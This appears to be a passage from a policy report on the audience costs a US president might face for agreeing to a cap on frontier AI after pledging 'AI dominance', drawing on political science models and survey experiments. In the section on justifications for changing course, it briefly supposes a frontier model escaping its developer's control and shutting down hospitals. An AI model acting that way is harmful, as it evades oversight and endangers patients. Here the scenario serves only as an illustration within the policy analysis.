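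Voters punished Jimmy Carter for failing to free the American hostages in Iran because they considered his policy weak, and they would probably have done so even if he had made no threats. Snyder and Borghard point out that public opinion had turned hawkish before he threatened force in April 1980. By January, 58 per cent of Americans in one poll already thought he should have acted more strongly. In the inequality, Carter's losses therefore belong mostly to P. Similarly, if the public disliked the AI cap because it wanted to beat China, a president who agreed to the cap would lose support with or without the 2025 announcements.

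Defenders of the theory have three answers. One is that leaders who feared punishment never backed down, so the historical cases leave them out. Snyder and Borghard reply that leaders sometimes get caught out, and that a theory about the risk of punishment needs some leaders to run the risk. Slantchev argues that leaders would not work so hard to keep their threats vague if they could break clear ones without consequence. He also finds a case of punishment in Trachtenberg's own evidence. In the Moroccan crisis of 1911, the German foreign secretary, Alfred von Kiderlen-Wächter, deliberately stirred up nationalist feeling, and the government suffered badly when it accepted a settlement that the public saw as humiliating.

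Evidence that voters care mainly about policy does not rule out an audience cost. The strongest defense of the theory on this point is Ashworth and Ramsay (2022), *The accountability of politicians in international crises and the nature of audience cost*, which works out how citizens should reward and punish leaders if they care only about results. The best strategy includes punishing any leader who starts a crisis and then backs down, even though these citizens place no value on consistency for its own sake, because punishment discourages future leaders from starting crises they don't intend to finish. It is less clear that this reasoning applies to AI. A crisis exposes citizens to the risk of war, whereas a boast about dominance exposes them to very little risk, so they have less reason to deter the next one.

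The 2025 language does worse than a typical crisis threat on these four tests: a commitment, a visible breach, an attentive audience and a public that minds inconsistency. The Action Plan's sentence about having the world's most powerful AI systems comes closest to passing. The ordinary audience cost of a cap is probably small among the general public, but it could be larger among senators and officials who follow the subject, remember what the president said and have staff to look it up.

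### Race language without a broken promise

The 2025 language could also obstruct a cap by changing which arguments a politician can respectably make. Ronald Krebs and Patrick Thaddeus Jackson called this process rhetorical coercion in *Twisting Tongues and Twisting Arms* (2007). If a politician makes a claim publicly, in terms the audience already accepts, an opponent may have no acceptable way to answer and may give in while privately disagreeing.

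If a senator says that America is in a race with China and that a cap would mean stopping before the finish, the president can either deny that there is a race or argue that the cap will help America win it. Trump has ruled out the first answer for himself, and Vance would struggle to give it too. A Democrat could try it, but may sound naive or unpatriotic if most of the audience is used to thinking of AI as a race. Any of them could give the second answer, but it would restrict what they can sign, because they would have to defend every term of the agreement as a way of staying ahead. An equal ceiling is hard to defend that way, even if it makes both countries safer.

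In this example, the damage appears in P of the inequality, because a limit that people might have seen as a safety measure now looks like a surrender. It can also reduce B, if officials who think a cap would prevent accidents keep quiet about it. A is unaffected because nobody has broken a promise.

Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, collects many examples of American politicians and companies using the race in this way. He calls the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the "Regulation Sacrifice". When Ted Cruz announced a Senate hearing in 2025, he said the way to beat China was "to outrace them in innovation" rather than burden developers with European-style rules. OpenAI told the administration that state regulation of AI could "undermine" national security. Amodei warned Congress in 2023 of grave dangers from AI within two or three years, but in Abiri's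 account he also argued that an American pause would hand power to hostile countries. Abiri argues that when people treat each rule as a question of national survival, leniency becomes the only patriotic choice. He thinks the same narrative has reduced international efforts to statements of principle with no force.

His examples show that people use the argument, but they are weaker evidence that it works, since he does not compare similar proposals debated with and without talk of a race. The argument failed in one of his own cases. Supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI regulation warned that America would lose to China without it. The House of Representatives passed the ban in May 2025, but it did not become law, so enough legislators were evidently able to reject the argument and survive politically.

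The examples also predate Trump's second term. Abiri dates the dominance of the race narrative to 2022 and quotes Democrats as well as Republicans. In his farewell address in January 2025, Biden said that America, not China, must lead the world in developing AI. Rendall and colleagues mention an official commission that in 2024 recommended a programme to acquire AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project. Trump's announcements gave the idea presidential authority, but a politician who wanted to call a cap a surrender could have done so without them.

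Most of the argument that Abiri documents opposes rules that would bind only Americans. He says it results in a reluctance to accept strict limits at home "absent comparable commitments by adversaries". A cap that also bound China would supply those commitments. Opponents would then have to argue that China would cheat, or that America could win outright if it kept going. Both are serious arguments, but they concern inspection and technical forecasts, and a president can produce evidence on those. Race language would therefore probably hurt a unilateral pause more than a mutual cap with good verification.

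### Whether the words matter at all

A sceptic could accept everything above and still say that the language has no effect of its own. On this view, American officials talk about dominance because they believe that China is dangerous and that AI will decide the balance of power, and companies repeat it because they dislike regulation. Those beliefs and interests would block a cap even if Trump had given his order a plainer name. Abiri himself says that the Regulation Sacrifice survives because it serves powerful interests.

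In the Fashoda crisis of 1898, Britain and France both claimed a remote post on the upper Nile. The British prime minister, Lord Salisbury, published his hard-line diplomatic correspondence, after which even small concessions became very difficult. Snyder and Borghard point out that the public and much of the cabinet were already demanding firmness, while Salisbury was inclined to be flexible. He published because of that pressure, so it is easy to mistake the order of events and conclude that his own words trapped him. Slantchev reads the same crisis as support for the theory that leaders can be trapped this way, since publication stoked the public anger further, whatever Salisbury had intended. Both readings could be right, because words prompted by public feeling can make that feeling harder to resist.

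For AI, the sceptic's case is strongest where interests have stayed the same, and it weakens if they change while the language persists. By November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were both proposing limits, yet an opponent of a cap could still quote Amodei's 2023 testimony or OpenAI's 2025 submission against them. Beliefs can also go out of date. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, although Abiri quotes Xi urging his country to seize the high ground in AI. If Rendall and colleagues are right, official talk of a race may be sustaining a belief that China is racing, which would otherwise have weakened. That would be an effect of the language itself. To demonstrate it, a researcher would have to test whether people with the same interests and the same information about China judged a cap differently depending on how much race talk they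 had heard.

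## Why a hard-line president might pay less

Richard Nixon built a strong anti-communist record in the 1950s and 1960s, then went to Beijing in 1972 to meet Mao Zedong. The visit gave rise to the saying "only Nixon could go to China", which means that an opponent of a policy can sometimes adopt it more safely than a supporter can. In theory, people see a president's earlier hard line as a reason to believe that his compromise is a good one, rather than as a promise he has broken. If this applies to AI, the promises of 2025 could make a cap easier for Trump to defend.

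### What voters learn from a reluctant signer

In *When Does It Take a Nixon to Go to China?*, the economists Cukierman and Tommasi (1998) assume that politicians in office know more than voters about whether a policy will work. Voters cannot simply take a politician's word for it, because they are also unsure what that politician wants. When a president praises an agreement, a voter cannot tell whether conditions favour it or the president just likes agreements. Cukierman and Tommasi found that, in some circumstances, a governing party's chances of re-election rise as its proposals become less typical of it.

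Suppose voters think it equally likely that China would keep to a cap and that it would cheat. Both a hawk and a dove would sign if China was going to comply. If China was going to cheat, the dove would still sign four times out of five, but the hawk only one time in ten. Once the dove has signed, a voter should put the chance of Chinese compliance at 56 per cent, barely higher than before. Once the hawk has signed the same document, the voter should put it at 91 per cent. (These figures are invented.)

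In a 1995 draft of the paper, Cukierman and Tommasi write that such reversals are more likely when the policy change is large and rare, needs public approval, and has results far in the future, so that people have to judge it before they can see its effects. A cap on frontier AI fits all of these conditions fairly well. But the unlikely party has the advantage only on drastic changes. Moderate steps are still more likely to come from the party that has always favoured them, so a dove might be at no disadvantage in setting up a hotline for AI incidents.

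Trust matters most when the other side is a rival. *The Politics of Risking Peace* (Schultz 2005) models two states, neither of which knows at first what the other wants, that have two rounds to learn whether they can cooperate. According to *To Agree or Not to Agree* (Goldfien 2025), Schultz also argued that a hawkish party that tries diplomacy moves towards the political centre, where it may win over the median voter.

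All of this lowers P, the policy losses in the inequality B > P + A, because fewer people think the cap is a bad deal. It does not remove A, the audience cost, so a president could gain credibility from his record and still lose support for being inconsistent.

The argument also depends on what people disagree about. *Why Only Nixon Could Go to China* (Cowen and Sutter, 1998) separates issues that depend on information, on which everyone could in principle agree, from issues that depend on values, on which they could not. A hawk's signature might reassure a voter who fears that China will cheat, but it gives no relevant information to a voter who wants America to be first. The more Americans come to value AI supremacy for its own sake, the less a president's toughness will help him persuade them to accept a cap that gives it up.

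### Senators, experts and the price of approval

*The Ratification Premium* (Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, 2018) applies the information argument to arms control treaties. Its model has three American players. The president negotiates the treaty. The pivotal legislator casts the deciding vote on it. In a full Senate, this is the 67th most favourable senator, who from January 2027 will probably be a Republican. The endorser is a legislator who specialises in defence and knows as much about the rival as the president does.

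The rival will either carry out its side of the treaty (the good state) or renege (the bad state). The president and the endorser know which, but the pivotal legislator does not. The president decides what to sign, the endorser decides whether to back the treaty, and the pivotal legislator then votes.

Kreps and colleagues leave voters out of their analysis, partly because voters seldom follow the details of arms control. In a Pew survey of December 2010, just before the Senate voted on New START, 83 per cent of Americans said they had heard little or nothing about the nuclear treaty.

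Each player judges an outcome by the same formula:

U = (1 − m_D) + g · m_D / (m_D + m_F)

U is the player's overall satisfaction. The home country spends a share m_D of its resources on its armed forces, and the foreign rival spends a share m_F of its own. The first part, 1 − m_D, is the share the home country has left for everything else. The fraction is the home country's share of whatever the two are competing for, such as territory or influence. The weight g, which is higher for hawks than for doves, is how much the player cares about that share compared with ordinary consumption.

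Suppose both countries start with an effort of 0.4 and agree to cut it to 0.2. Before the treaty, U is 0.6 + g/2. If the rival complies, U rises to 0.8 + g/2, so every player gains 0.2, however hawkish. If the rival cheats and stays at 0.4, the home country's share falls from a half to a third, and U becomes 0.8 + g/3. The change is then

0.2 − g/6

If the rival cheats, a dove with g = 0.6 still gains 0.1, because he values the money saved more than the ground lost, while a hawk with g = 1.8 loses 0.1. The dove would therefore sign even if he knew the rival would cheat, so a senator learns nothing about the rival from his signature. The hawk would sign only if he expected the rival to comply.

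Kreps and colleagues distinguish five kinds of president. The numbers in the table are invented to fit their definitions. The rival demands an American cut of at least 10 units, the endorser will accept a cut of up to 20, and the pivotal legislator one of up to 30.

| President | Ideal cut if the rival complies | Largest cut he would make even if it cheats | What he signs in the good state | Senate |
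|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk | 0 | 0 | Nothing | No vote |
| Moderate hawk | 5 | 0 | 10, the rival's minimum | Approves |
| Moderate | 25 | 0 | 25 | Approves |
| Moderate dove | 40 | 10 | 30, the most the Senate will accept | Approves |
| Dove | 50 | 35 | 20, or a deeper cut at some risk | Approves 20, may reject more |

In this model, only a dove has a credibility problem with senators. They trust a moderate's treaty as much as a moderate hawk's, so dominance language would help a president they had suspected of being a dove but do little for one they already considered moderate. A president who really was too hawkish to meet the rival's minimum demand would have no treaty to submit.

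The dove in the table wants a cut of 30 units, which the pivotal legislator would accept if she knew the rival would comply. But if the Senate always approved 30, he would propose it even when the rival would not comply. To discourage that, the Senate has to reject some of his treaties, including some the rival would comply with. He can avoid the risk of rejection by settling for 20, which the endorser will support without asking for anything in return.

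He can also win the endorser's support with a side payment. Suppose the endorser would want 4 units to back a cut of 30 in the good state, and 12 units to back the same cut in the bad state, where it would be more dangerous. The president offers 4 and the endorser accepts. Other senators can see the payment and know the endorser would have refused it in the bad state, so they can trust the endorsement even though the president bought it. Buying the pivotal legislator's vote directly would take a larger payment. She does not know which state they are in, so he would have to offer more than a president in the bad state would be willing to pay.

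These payments are the ratification premium, and they are larger for more dovish presidents. In an online appendix, Kreps and colleagues show that a dovish president's best package contains the cut that someone halfway between him and the endorser in hawkishness would prefer. He gets a smaller cut than he wanted and still has to make a payment, so in some cases he would do better to offer nothing and risk a defeat.

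The payment is usually military spending that the treaty does not restrict, because an unrelated favour would weaken the endorser's claim that the package is safe. Barack Obama, for example, promised money to modernise nuclear weapons while seeking approval of New START. In return for supporting a cap on frontier AI, senators might ask for military AI programmes, stronger cyber defences or tighter controls on chip exports. Kreps and colleagues leave out the possibility that the rival foresees the side payments and withdraws. Chinese negotiators might well withdraw if Washington won senators' support for a limit on AI by expanding the military use of AI.

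A senator from the other party may also want to deny the president a victory. In the model, this has the same effect as making the senator more hawkish, and outsiders cannot easily tell the two motives apart. Polarisation therefore raises the premium, especially for Democratic presidents, and gives them a reason to prefer executive agreements to treaties.

### A country that starts ahead

Kreps and colleagues wrote their formula about weapons, and this report extends it to AI. Let m_D and m_F now stand for the shares of their resources that the United States and China, respectively, devote to frontier AI. Suppose the United States starts at 0.6 and China at 0.3. The United States then has two-thirds of the combined effort and, by the formula, gets two-thirds of whatever the two countries are competing for.

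| Outcome | American effort | Chinese effort | American share | Change in U if g = 1.5 | Change in U if g = 2.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 0.6 | 0.3 | Two-thirds | 0 | 0 |
| Both halve their effort | 0.3 | 0.15 | Two-thirds | +0.30 | +0.30 |
| Both agree to halve, but China cheats | 0.3 | 0.3 | One half | +0.05 | −0.10 |
| Equal ceiling of 0.3, which China respects | 0.3 | 0.3 | One half | +0.05 | −0.10 |

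The player with g = 1.5 is a dove because he gains a little even when China cheats. Unlike the dove in the earlier example, he also meets a technical condition in the appendix, that g must be more than four times the rival's effort.

If both countries halve their effort and comply, the hawk gains as much as the dove, because the United States keeps its proportional lead. An equal ceiling, even if China respected it, would leave the United States exactly where it would be if it halved its effort and China broke the agreement. Better inspection could therefore persuade the hawk to accept the proportional cut, but no inspection could make the equal ceiling attractive to him. Dominance language thus conflicts more with parity than with restraint itself, as the wording of the 2025 texts suggested.

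The formula leaves out the main reason for a cap, the danger of the technology itself. If r is the value a player puts on the lower risk of disaster, the change under an equal ceiling becomes 0.3 − g/6 + r, and the hawk with g = 2.4 signs if r is greater than 0.1. Senators who saw a champion of dominance accept parity could then infer that his advisers had learned something alarming about frontier AI.

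The formula also treats every cut as a saving. That is reasonable for missiles, which governments buy with taxes, but companies pay for most frontier AI and expect to profit from it, so the backers of Stargate would not see a smaller programme as money freed for other things. A dove on AI is therefore more likely to be someone who fears the technology and would slow it whatever China did. Senators would have the same reason to doubt an agreement he signed, but they would suspect him of exaggerating the danger rather than wanting to save money.

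### Whether wanting dominance makes a president a hawk

Goldfien defines hawks by their preference for confrontation, whereas Kreps and colleagues define them by how much they value the contested prize. Trump's order on "global AI dominance" suggests that he values the prize highly, but it does not name or threaten a rival. He has since allowed some sales of advanced chips to China and promised "joint guardrails" with Xi. Voters may conclude that he wants America to be first and also enjoys making deals. If they think he would sign a weak agreement just to make a deal, they have as much reason to distrust an agreement he signs as one signed by a dove.

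On AI regulation, his reluctance is more convincing. He revoked Biden's safety order and spent much of 2025 removing other restrictions, so few people could suspect him of having wanted a cap all along. But this reputation comes largely from what he did. Any politician planning to sign a cap could first give a few speeches about dominance, so sensible voters would discount them. In Cukierman and Tommasi's draft, a proposal is informative because it commits the incumbent to a policy and may hurt him politically. Speeches about dominance commit him to much less.

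Trump could therefore have had most of the hawk's advantage from his decisions alone, without using the word "dominance", but the audience cost comes from his words. The language may still help with people who have heard the slogans but know little about his decisions. For everyone else, it probably raises the domestic cost of a cap more than it raises the president's credibility in defending one.

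Even specialists disagree about who is a hawk. In their 1995 draft, Cukierman and Tommasi listed Nixon, the Israeli prime minister Menachem Begin and the Egyptian president Anwar Sadat as hawks. Sadat had attacked Israel in 1973 and later made peace with it. In the abstract of another version, they name only Begin and Nixon. Goldfien classifies Sadat as a dove because he had sought an agreement since his first months in office. American voters would have to judge a president's motives during the debate over a cap, without the full career that scholars could study in Sadat's case.

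The hawk's advantage also disappears if the audience knows as much as the leader. A president has intelligence reports, which most senators lack, on whether China is likely to cheat. But he has no such advantage in judging how dangerous frontier systems are, because their developers know at least as much as he does and argue about it in public. Kreps and colleagues warn that their model may fit trade policy less well than arms control, since trade has many organised interests that inform Congress and want concessions of their own. AI resembles trade in this respect, because a cap would affect chipmakers, cloud companies and data-centre builders, all of which could hire experts to dispute the president's account.

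### What a successor would inherit

Cukierman and Tommasi assume that voters know roughly where each party stands but cannot see every shift in the balance between its factions. A Republican successor who signed a cap would therefore have some of the hawk's advantage from the party's reputation alone. Voters would also wonder whether the facts about AI had changed or a different faction had taken over the party.

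Vance would have more of this advantage than a governor who had said little about AI. The governor would be safe from a charge of inconsistency, but voters would have less reason to think he had signed the agreement reluctantly.

A Democrat would have to rely on someone else's credibility. In the model, an endorser needs only to be well informed and unwilling to accept a bad deal. Senators with a record of toughness on China could qualify, as could people outside Congress. Obama recruited former Republican secretaries of state to support New START. Rubio, who called winning the AI race "non-negotiable", would be an unusually persuasive supporter of a Democrat's cap. For the same reason, he could demand large concessions or refuse for the sake of his party. The 2025 language could thus increase the value of a few Republican endorsements that a Democrat would need to make concessions to get.

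### When the hawk does not want an agreement

A hawk's advantage at home helps only if the hawk signs an agreement. Goldfien, who teaches at the US Naval War College, argues that peace with a rival requires leaders who are willing to negotiate and can win support for it at home. Voters find hawks more credible because they know hawks dislike compromise, but that dislike also makes hawks less likely to seek an agreement. Voters distrust doves because doves are keen to negotiate.

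If, to use invented numbers again, a hawk had a 10 per cent chance of signing a cap and a 90 per cent chance of getting it approved, the chance of a cap taking effect would be 9 per cent. A dove with a 60 per cent chance of signing and a 40 per cent chance of approval would have a 24 per cent chance, despite being much less credible. A hawk can therefore be better able than a dove to defend a cap but less likely to bring one into effect.

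Goldfien thinks hawks have the advantage in making peace when voters can remove the leader, because credibility then matters more than the leader's own wishes. In an autocracy, the leader's wishes matter more, so a dove is the better peacemaker. On this view, the most promising pair of leaders is a democratic hawk and an autocratic dove.

Begin and Sadat were such a pair. Begin had long opposed giving up land for peace, so when he agreed to return the Sinai peninsula to Egypt, many Israelis concluded that if even he accepted this, there must be no alternative. Just before the Israeli parliament voted on the Camp David accords of 1978, 75 per cent of the public supported them. Sadat did not need that kind of support. Egyptian security men broke up student protests against his trip to Jerusalem, and he kept negotiating after several of his foreign ministers had resigned.

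Goldfien's other case is Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev. Both cases pair a hawkish leader of a democracy with a dovish leader of an autocracy, and both succeeded. They are good evidence that this combination can work, but not that other combinations do worse. Goldfien suggests that researchers next examine the full set of international rivalries, which number more than a hundred in some datasets.

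Trump does not fit neatly into this scheme because he leads a democracy but may not run again, so voters cannot remove him. By Goldfien's reasoning, his own wishes therefore matter more and his credibility with the public matters less. A political understanding with Xi would have the same effect, because it needs no vote in Congress. The hawk's advantage would matter more to a successor who faced re-election and needed 67 votes in the Senate, though that successor would probably have less of it.

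A rival government also has preferences about whom it deals with. Mao told Nixon that he "preferred rightists" because they could do what the left only talked about. But *Hawks, Doves, and International Cooperation* (Clare, 2014) concludes that a dove with a hawkish opposition at home has more bargaining leverage, because the rival would rather make concessions now than see the dove replaced by someone less accommodating. On that logic, Beijing might offer a Democrat better terms than it would offer Trump, and better terms would make the agreement easier to get through the Senate.

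China's leader faces no competitive election, so in Goldfien's theory whether he wants a cap matters more than whether he can persuade the Chinese public to accept one. Goldfien concludes that ending today's rivalries may require a fairly hawkish Western leader, but that a dovish leader in Beijing or Moscow could be just as important.

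## Survey experiments on leaders who change course

The largest audience costs tend to be missing from the historical record, so political scientists have turned to survey experiments. They write a short scenario about a president, vary one detail, such as whether he made a threat, and randomly assign each participant to read one version. If the groups are large enough, a clear difference in their approval of the president must come from that detail.

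### Empty threats

Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, used this method to give the first direct evidence that audience costs exist. In 2004, a representative sample of 1,127 American adults read that one country had sent its army to take over a neighbour. In half the stories the president stayed out, and in the other half he made a threat and did not carry it out. The invader won in both versions. When the president stayed out, 33 per cent of respondents disapproved of him, compared with 49 per cent when he made an empty threat. The audience cost is the difference, 16 percentage points (between 10 and 22, allowing for sampling error). This cost was larger among politically active citizens.

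The two presidents differed in more than consistency, as Chaudoin (2012), in *Promises or Policies?*, pointed out. One of them had threatened a war, and a dove might have disapproved of that even if he had kept his word. Kertzer and Brutger (2016), in *Decomposing Audience Costs*, call this a belligerence cost. They distinguish it from the inconsistency cost, which is the audience cost in the traditional sense. If 6 of Tomz's 16 points came from people who disliked the threat itself, only 10 would be left for inconsistency. (That split is invented.)

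For a cap on frontier AI, only the inconsistency cost matters. Voters who disliked the talk of dominance could hold it against the president from 2025 onwards, so they have no reason to turn against him again when he gives it up, and some might come back. Hawks are the most likely to mind the inconsistency, since they tend to worry that it damages the country's reputation, while doves worry as much about belligerence as about inconsistency.

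*What is the mechanism underlying audience costs?* (2019) questions the evidence for the theory more broadly, because the scenarios in earlier experiments don't separate the possible reasons for disapproving of a leader. Besides inconsistency and belligerence, it considers incompetence. A president who threatens and then retreats may simply seem to have misjudged the situation. A president who signed a cap on frontier AI after years of promising victory could give the same impression, and an opponent could use it against him without calling him a liar.

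### Threats dropped and promises broken

If people dislike inconsistency as such, a president should also lose support for promising to stay out of a war and then joining it. Levy, McKoy and colleagues tested this in *Backing Out or Backing In?* (2015). In the summer of 2014, they surveyed 2,226 people through Mechanical Turk, an Amazon website where people do small tasks for pay. The sample was young, with 86 per cent under 44, compared with 44 per cent of American adults. Each of six groups of about 370 people read a different version of Tomz's invasion story.

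| What the president said | What he then did | Reason given for changing course | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The United States would stay out | Stayed out | No change | 51% |
| He would send forces if the attack continued | Stayed out | None | 29% |
| He would send forces if the attack continued | Stayed out | New information and expert agreement | 65% |
| He would send forces if the attack continued | Sent forces | No change | 53% |
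| The United States would stay out | Sent forces | None | 41% |
| The United States would stay out | Sent forces | New information and expert agreement | 51% |

Levy and colleagues compared presidents who took the same action but had said different things beforehand. A president who kept American forces at home after threatening to send them lost 22 points, and one who sent forces after promising to keep them home lost 12. Sampling error is considerable, so the first penalty could be anywhere from 16 to 30 points and the second from 4 to 19.

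The 12-point penalty is smaller, but it better isolates the effect of inconsistency. The president who broke his word had first made a peaceful promise, while the one who kept his word had first made a threat. If respondents disliked threats, they would have approved less of the consistent president, and the 12-point gap would understate the penalty for inconsistency.

The finding that the public also punishes a president for hardening a soft position has not held up well. *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs?* (2022), a preprint, repeats the experiment with data from July and August 2021. Respondents again punished the president who dropped a threat, but they were no less supportive of one who went to war after promising not to. The preprint concludes that earlier research may have overstated the importance of inconsistency, or that it matters only in some periods and contexts. A president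 who agreed to limit frontier AI after promising dominance would be softening a hard line, which is the kind of reversal that respondents punished in both experiments.

Levy and colleagues suggest why respondents objected less when a president broke a promise to stay out of a war than when he broke a threat to join one. The threat specified what would trigger American action and what the action would be, so respondents could easily tell when the president had failed to act. The promise to stay out had no conditions, and respondents may have assumed it applied only "at this time". They were also 8 points more likely to assume that the president had learned something new when he joined a war than when he backed out of one. A pledge of "global AI dominance" is at least as open-ended as the promise to stay out, and a sympathetic voter could just as easily assume it was temporary.

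Respondents also answered follow-up questions about why they disapproved. For both kinds of reversal, a large part of the reason was fear that other countries would stop believing American threats and promises. That reason applies poorly to a cap on frontier AI, because Trump made the dominance pledge to Americans and few foreign governments were relying on it. Signing an agreement with China could even make American promises more credible, if Washington then kept to it.

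### When the president has a reason

For two of the six groups, the story added that the president had received new information about whether involvement was in the national interest, and that military experts agreed with his decision. This raised approval from 29 to 65 per cent for the president who dropped his threat, 14 points above approval for the president who had never made one. Approval for the president who went to war after promising to stay out recovered to 51 per cent, statistically indistinguishable from the 53 per cent for the president who had said all along that he would fight.

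Levendusky and Horowitz had already tested this explanation in an experiment published in 2012. Chaudoin reports that without the explanation, an empty threat raised disapproval by about 22 points. Levy and colleagues report that with it, 39 per cent approved of the president who backed down and 33 per cent approved of one who never got involved, a difference that was not statistically significant. Both experiments suggest that a good reason can remove the penalty for backing down, but this one does not give solid evidence of a reward, as the other does.

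Even that 14-point advantage may have little to do with forgiveness. Readers of the new-information version learned that experts thought staying out was right, but readers of the version in which the president had stayed out from the start did not. If they had, their approval of the president might also have risen above 51 per cent, and the advantage might have shrunk or vanished. In the inequality B > P + A, the new information may have raised B or lowered P by making the policy look better, as well as reducing the audience cost, A. Either effect would help a president, but only a fall in A would show that people excuse a broken promise.

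In a later survey, Levy and colleagues tested the intelligence and the expert agreement separately. Each reduced the penalty by itself, and the intelligence reduced it slightly more. An explanation that offers nothing new does not seem to reduce it. *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining* (Trager and Vavreck 2011) described a president who backed down and then said that using force was not in American interests "at this time" and that he would rely on diplomacy. The audience cost was just as large as when he said nothing. A president who signed a cap and said only that the time was right should expect little help from that explanation.

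A serious AI incident would give the president a better justification for changing course than secret intelligence. If a frontier model escaped its developer's control and shut down hospitals in several states, voters would see the damage themselves rather than having to take his word. He would also be moving from a hard line to a softer one, the direction in which new information helped most.

This would probably be harder than the experiments suggest. The story presented the information as fact and gave readers no reason to doubt that the president had received it or that the experts agreed. After a real accident, specialists would argue about the cause, companies would blame one another, and some politicians would call for better laboratory security rather than a treaty with China. If the model were Chinese, others would demand that America move faster. *Evidence Can Change Partisan Minds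 but Less So in Hostile Contexts* (2025) found that evidence can change partisans' minds, but less so in hostile contexts. A president would therefore do best to link the accident to the cap early, before the parties had taken sides.

An incident also has to support the particular agreement the president signs. Proof that a very large model is dangerous would be a reason to limit the size of training runs, but a cyberattack by criminals using a small, freely available model would not. A president who cited such an attack might fare no better than the one who said that force was not in American interests.

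### Vague words and party labels

Trager and Vavreck also measured how much the wording of a commitment matters. Their first experiment, with 10,400 Americans in autumn 2006, again described a large country invading a small one while the United States did nothing. Approval was 40 per cent when the president had said from the start that he would stay out, 25 per cent when he had said that the United States "will not tolerate" the invasion, and 16 per cent when he had said that the American military would protect the smaller country. The vague threat lowered approval by about 15 points and the specific one by 24.

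Most of the 2025 language is closer to the vague threat, except for the Action Plan's demand for the world's most powerful AI systems. But a president can take only limited comfort from the experiment, since the president in it still lost 15 points after using a vague phrase. Readers of that story could see exactly what he had failed to do, because the invasion he would "not tolerate" went ahead a few lines later.

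The second experiment, with 2,500 people in October 2008, added scenarios in which the president went to war. Only 24 per cent approved of a president who made a specific threat and backed down, while 40 per cent approved of one who made the threat and fought, but lost over 4,000 American troops and failed to drive the invader out. After a threat, then, a failed war hurt his standing less than a retreat. If the public reacted the same way on AI, a president who had promised to win the race might prefer to stay in it even if he expected to lose. But a nation at war may rally behind its leader, and a competition between software companies has no obvious equivalent.

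The president's party made no difference to the penalty for an empty threat, but it did seem to matter to independent voters when a president stayed out from the beginning. Of the 47 independents who read these versions, 65 per cent disapproved of a Democrat who stayed out and 23 per cent disapproved of a Republican. With so few people, the gap of about 40 points is a rough estimate at best, but it looks like a very large hawk's advantage, since voters tend to think of Republicans as readier to use force. The whole sample showed no significant difference, mainly because Democrats and Republicans each favoured a president of their own party.

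The larger experiment gives firmer evidence on endorsements. A Democratic president's approval rose by 9 points when Republicans in Congress supported his decision to stay out, but a Republican who stayed out gained only 2 points from Democratic support. This fits the earlier argument that a Democrat who signed a cap would need a few Republican endorsements. It also suggests that Democrats' praise would do little for Trump if he signed one.

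The presidents in all these stories are unnamed. *Is There a Trump Effect?* examines whether Trump in particular loses support when he makes flippant threats and backs down. Earlier research had consistently found that people of both parties disapprove of leaders who put the country's credibility at risk. That finding might not apply to Trump, because his presidency was unusual, opinion about him was deeply polarised, and he had boasted that he could shoot somebody on Fifth Avenue without losing voters. If his supporters do make exceptions for him, the penalties measured for an unnamed president are too high for Trump, but they may be a better guide to what a Republican successor would face.

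### Commitments that do not involve war

All of this evidence comes from stories about invasions, but a cap on AI is a peacetime policy that affects companies and jobs. Chaudoin's trade experiment is closer to that case. In 2012 he recruited about 3,500 people through Mechanical Turk and told them about a fictional American manufacturer of metal brackets that was losing customers to a European competitor. Everyone read that restricting imports could save jobs at the company. Some also read that restrictions would violate trade agreements with Europe, which would sue. In the story, the president then imposed the restrictions.

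Approval was 68.8 per cent among people who had read no argument against restrictions and 58.0 per cent among those who had read about the trade agreements. This drop of almost 11 points is similar to the penalties in the war experiments. It was largest, at 14.0 points, among people who had said that the government should neither encourage nor discourage trade. Approval fell by 5.2 points among supporters of free trade and by 6.3 points among opponents, but neither drop was statistically significant.

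Chaudoin concludes that consistency matters mainly to people without a firm view of the policy. Opponents of import restrictions hardly need an old agreement as another reason to object, and supporters will not change their minds because of one. Overall, people's opinions on trade explained about eleven times as much of the variation in approval as the arguments they had read. The contrast between the groups is uncertain, however, because even the 14-point drop narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance, and the smaller drops might have met it in a larger sample.

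Some of the effect may also have come from hearing any objection. Chaudoin gave another group only a vague objection, that restrictions would have "adverse consequences". Among people with no view on trade, this lowered approval by 7.6 points. Hearing about the broken agreement lowered it by 6.3 points more than that, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In a debate over a cap on frontier AI, voters would hear many objections, such as that China would cheat or that investment would be lost, and the president's old speeches might add little to them.

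In a follow-up survey, Chaudoin asked some respondents about unemployment and foreign competition before they read the story. Among them, the effect of the trade agreements fell from about 10 points to 2.4. People seem to care less about whether a policy breaks a promise when they are thinking about how it will affect them. A president defending a cap would have good reason to talk about accidents, jobs or electricity bills, and to say as little as possible about who was winning the AI race.

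Another follow-up, with about 500 people, tested three objections to the restrictions separately: that the United States would be going back on its word, that Europe would retaliate, and that a court would rule the restrictions illegal. Each lowered approval by 10 to 12 points, though the statistical evidence was weakest for going back on its word. Only that objection applies to the dominance pledge, because foreign governments would have no grounds to retaliate if the United States stopped trying to dominate AI, and no court can enforce the pledge.

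The trade experiment also suggests that a successor to Trump might face some penalty for abandoning a promise he or she never made. The story did not say that the president had negotiated the agreements himself, so readers were reacting to the country's commitment rather than a personal one. But a new president can replace an old slogan more easily than a trade agreement, which is binding and has a foreign partner.

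People can also punish a president for dropping an economic threat, according to *Public Support for Economic and Military Coercion and Audience Costs*, a manuscript based on a survey of 657 American adults in December 2011. In the survey's scenario, Kazakhstan invades Uzbekistan and the president promises either sanctions or troops. On a scale from 0 to 10, a president who imposed the promised sanctions scored 7.20 and one who did not scored 3.80. For troops, the scores were 6.04 and 4.82. These gaps can't be compared with Tomz's because they reflect people's opinions of using sanctions or troops as well as of the broken promise.

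The more useful finding is that respondents' reactions depended on what they had wanted in the first place. If the invasion posed no threat to the United States, they did not punish a president for failing to send the troops he had promised, because few had been keen on sending them. They did punish him for dropping sanctions, which they had favoured. By that logic, a president who gave up AI dominance would lose the most support among people who had wanted it and very little among those who had never cared about it.

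### Peace offers from hawks and doves

Unlike the experiments described so far, those in *Hawks, Doves, and Peace* (2019) are about making peace with a rival. Mattes and Weeks found that hawks are better placed at home than doves to begin a reconciliation with a foreign enemy, which directly supports the saying that only Nixon could go to China.

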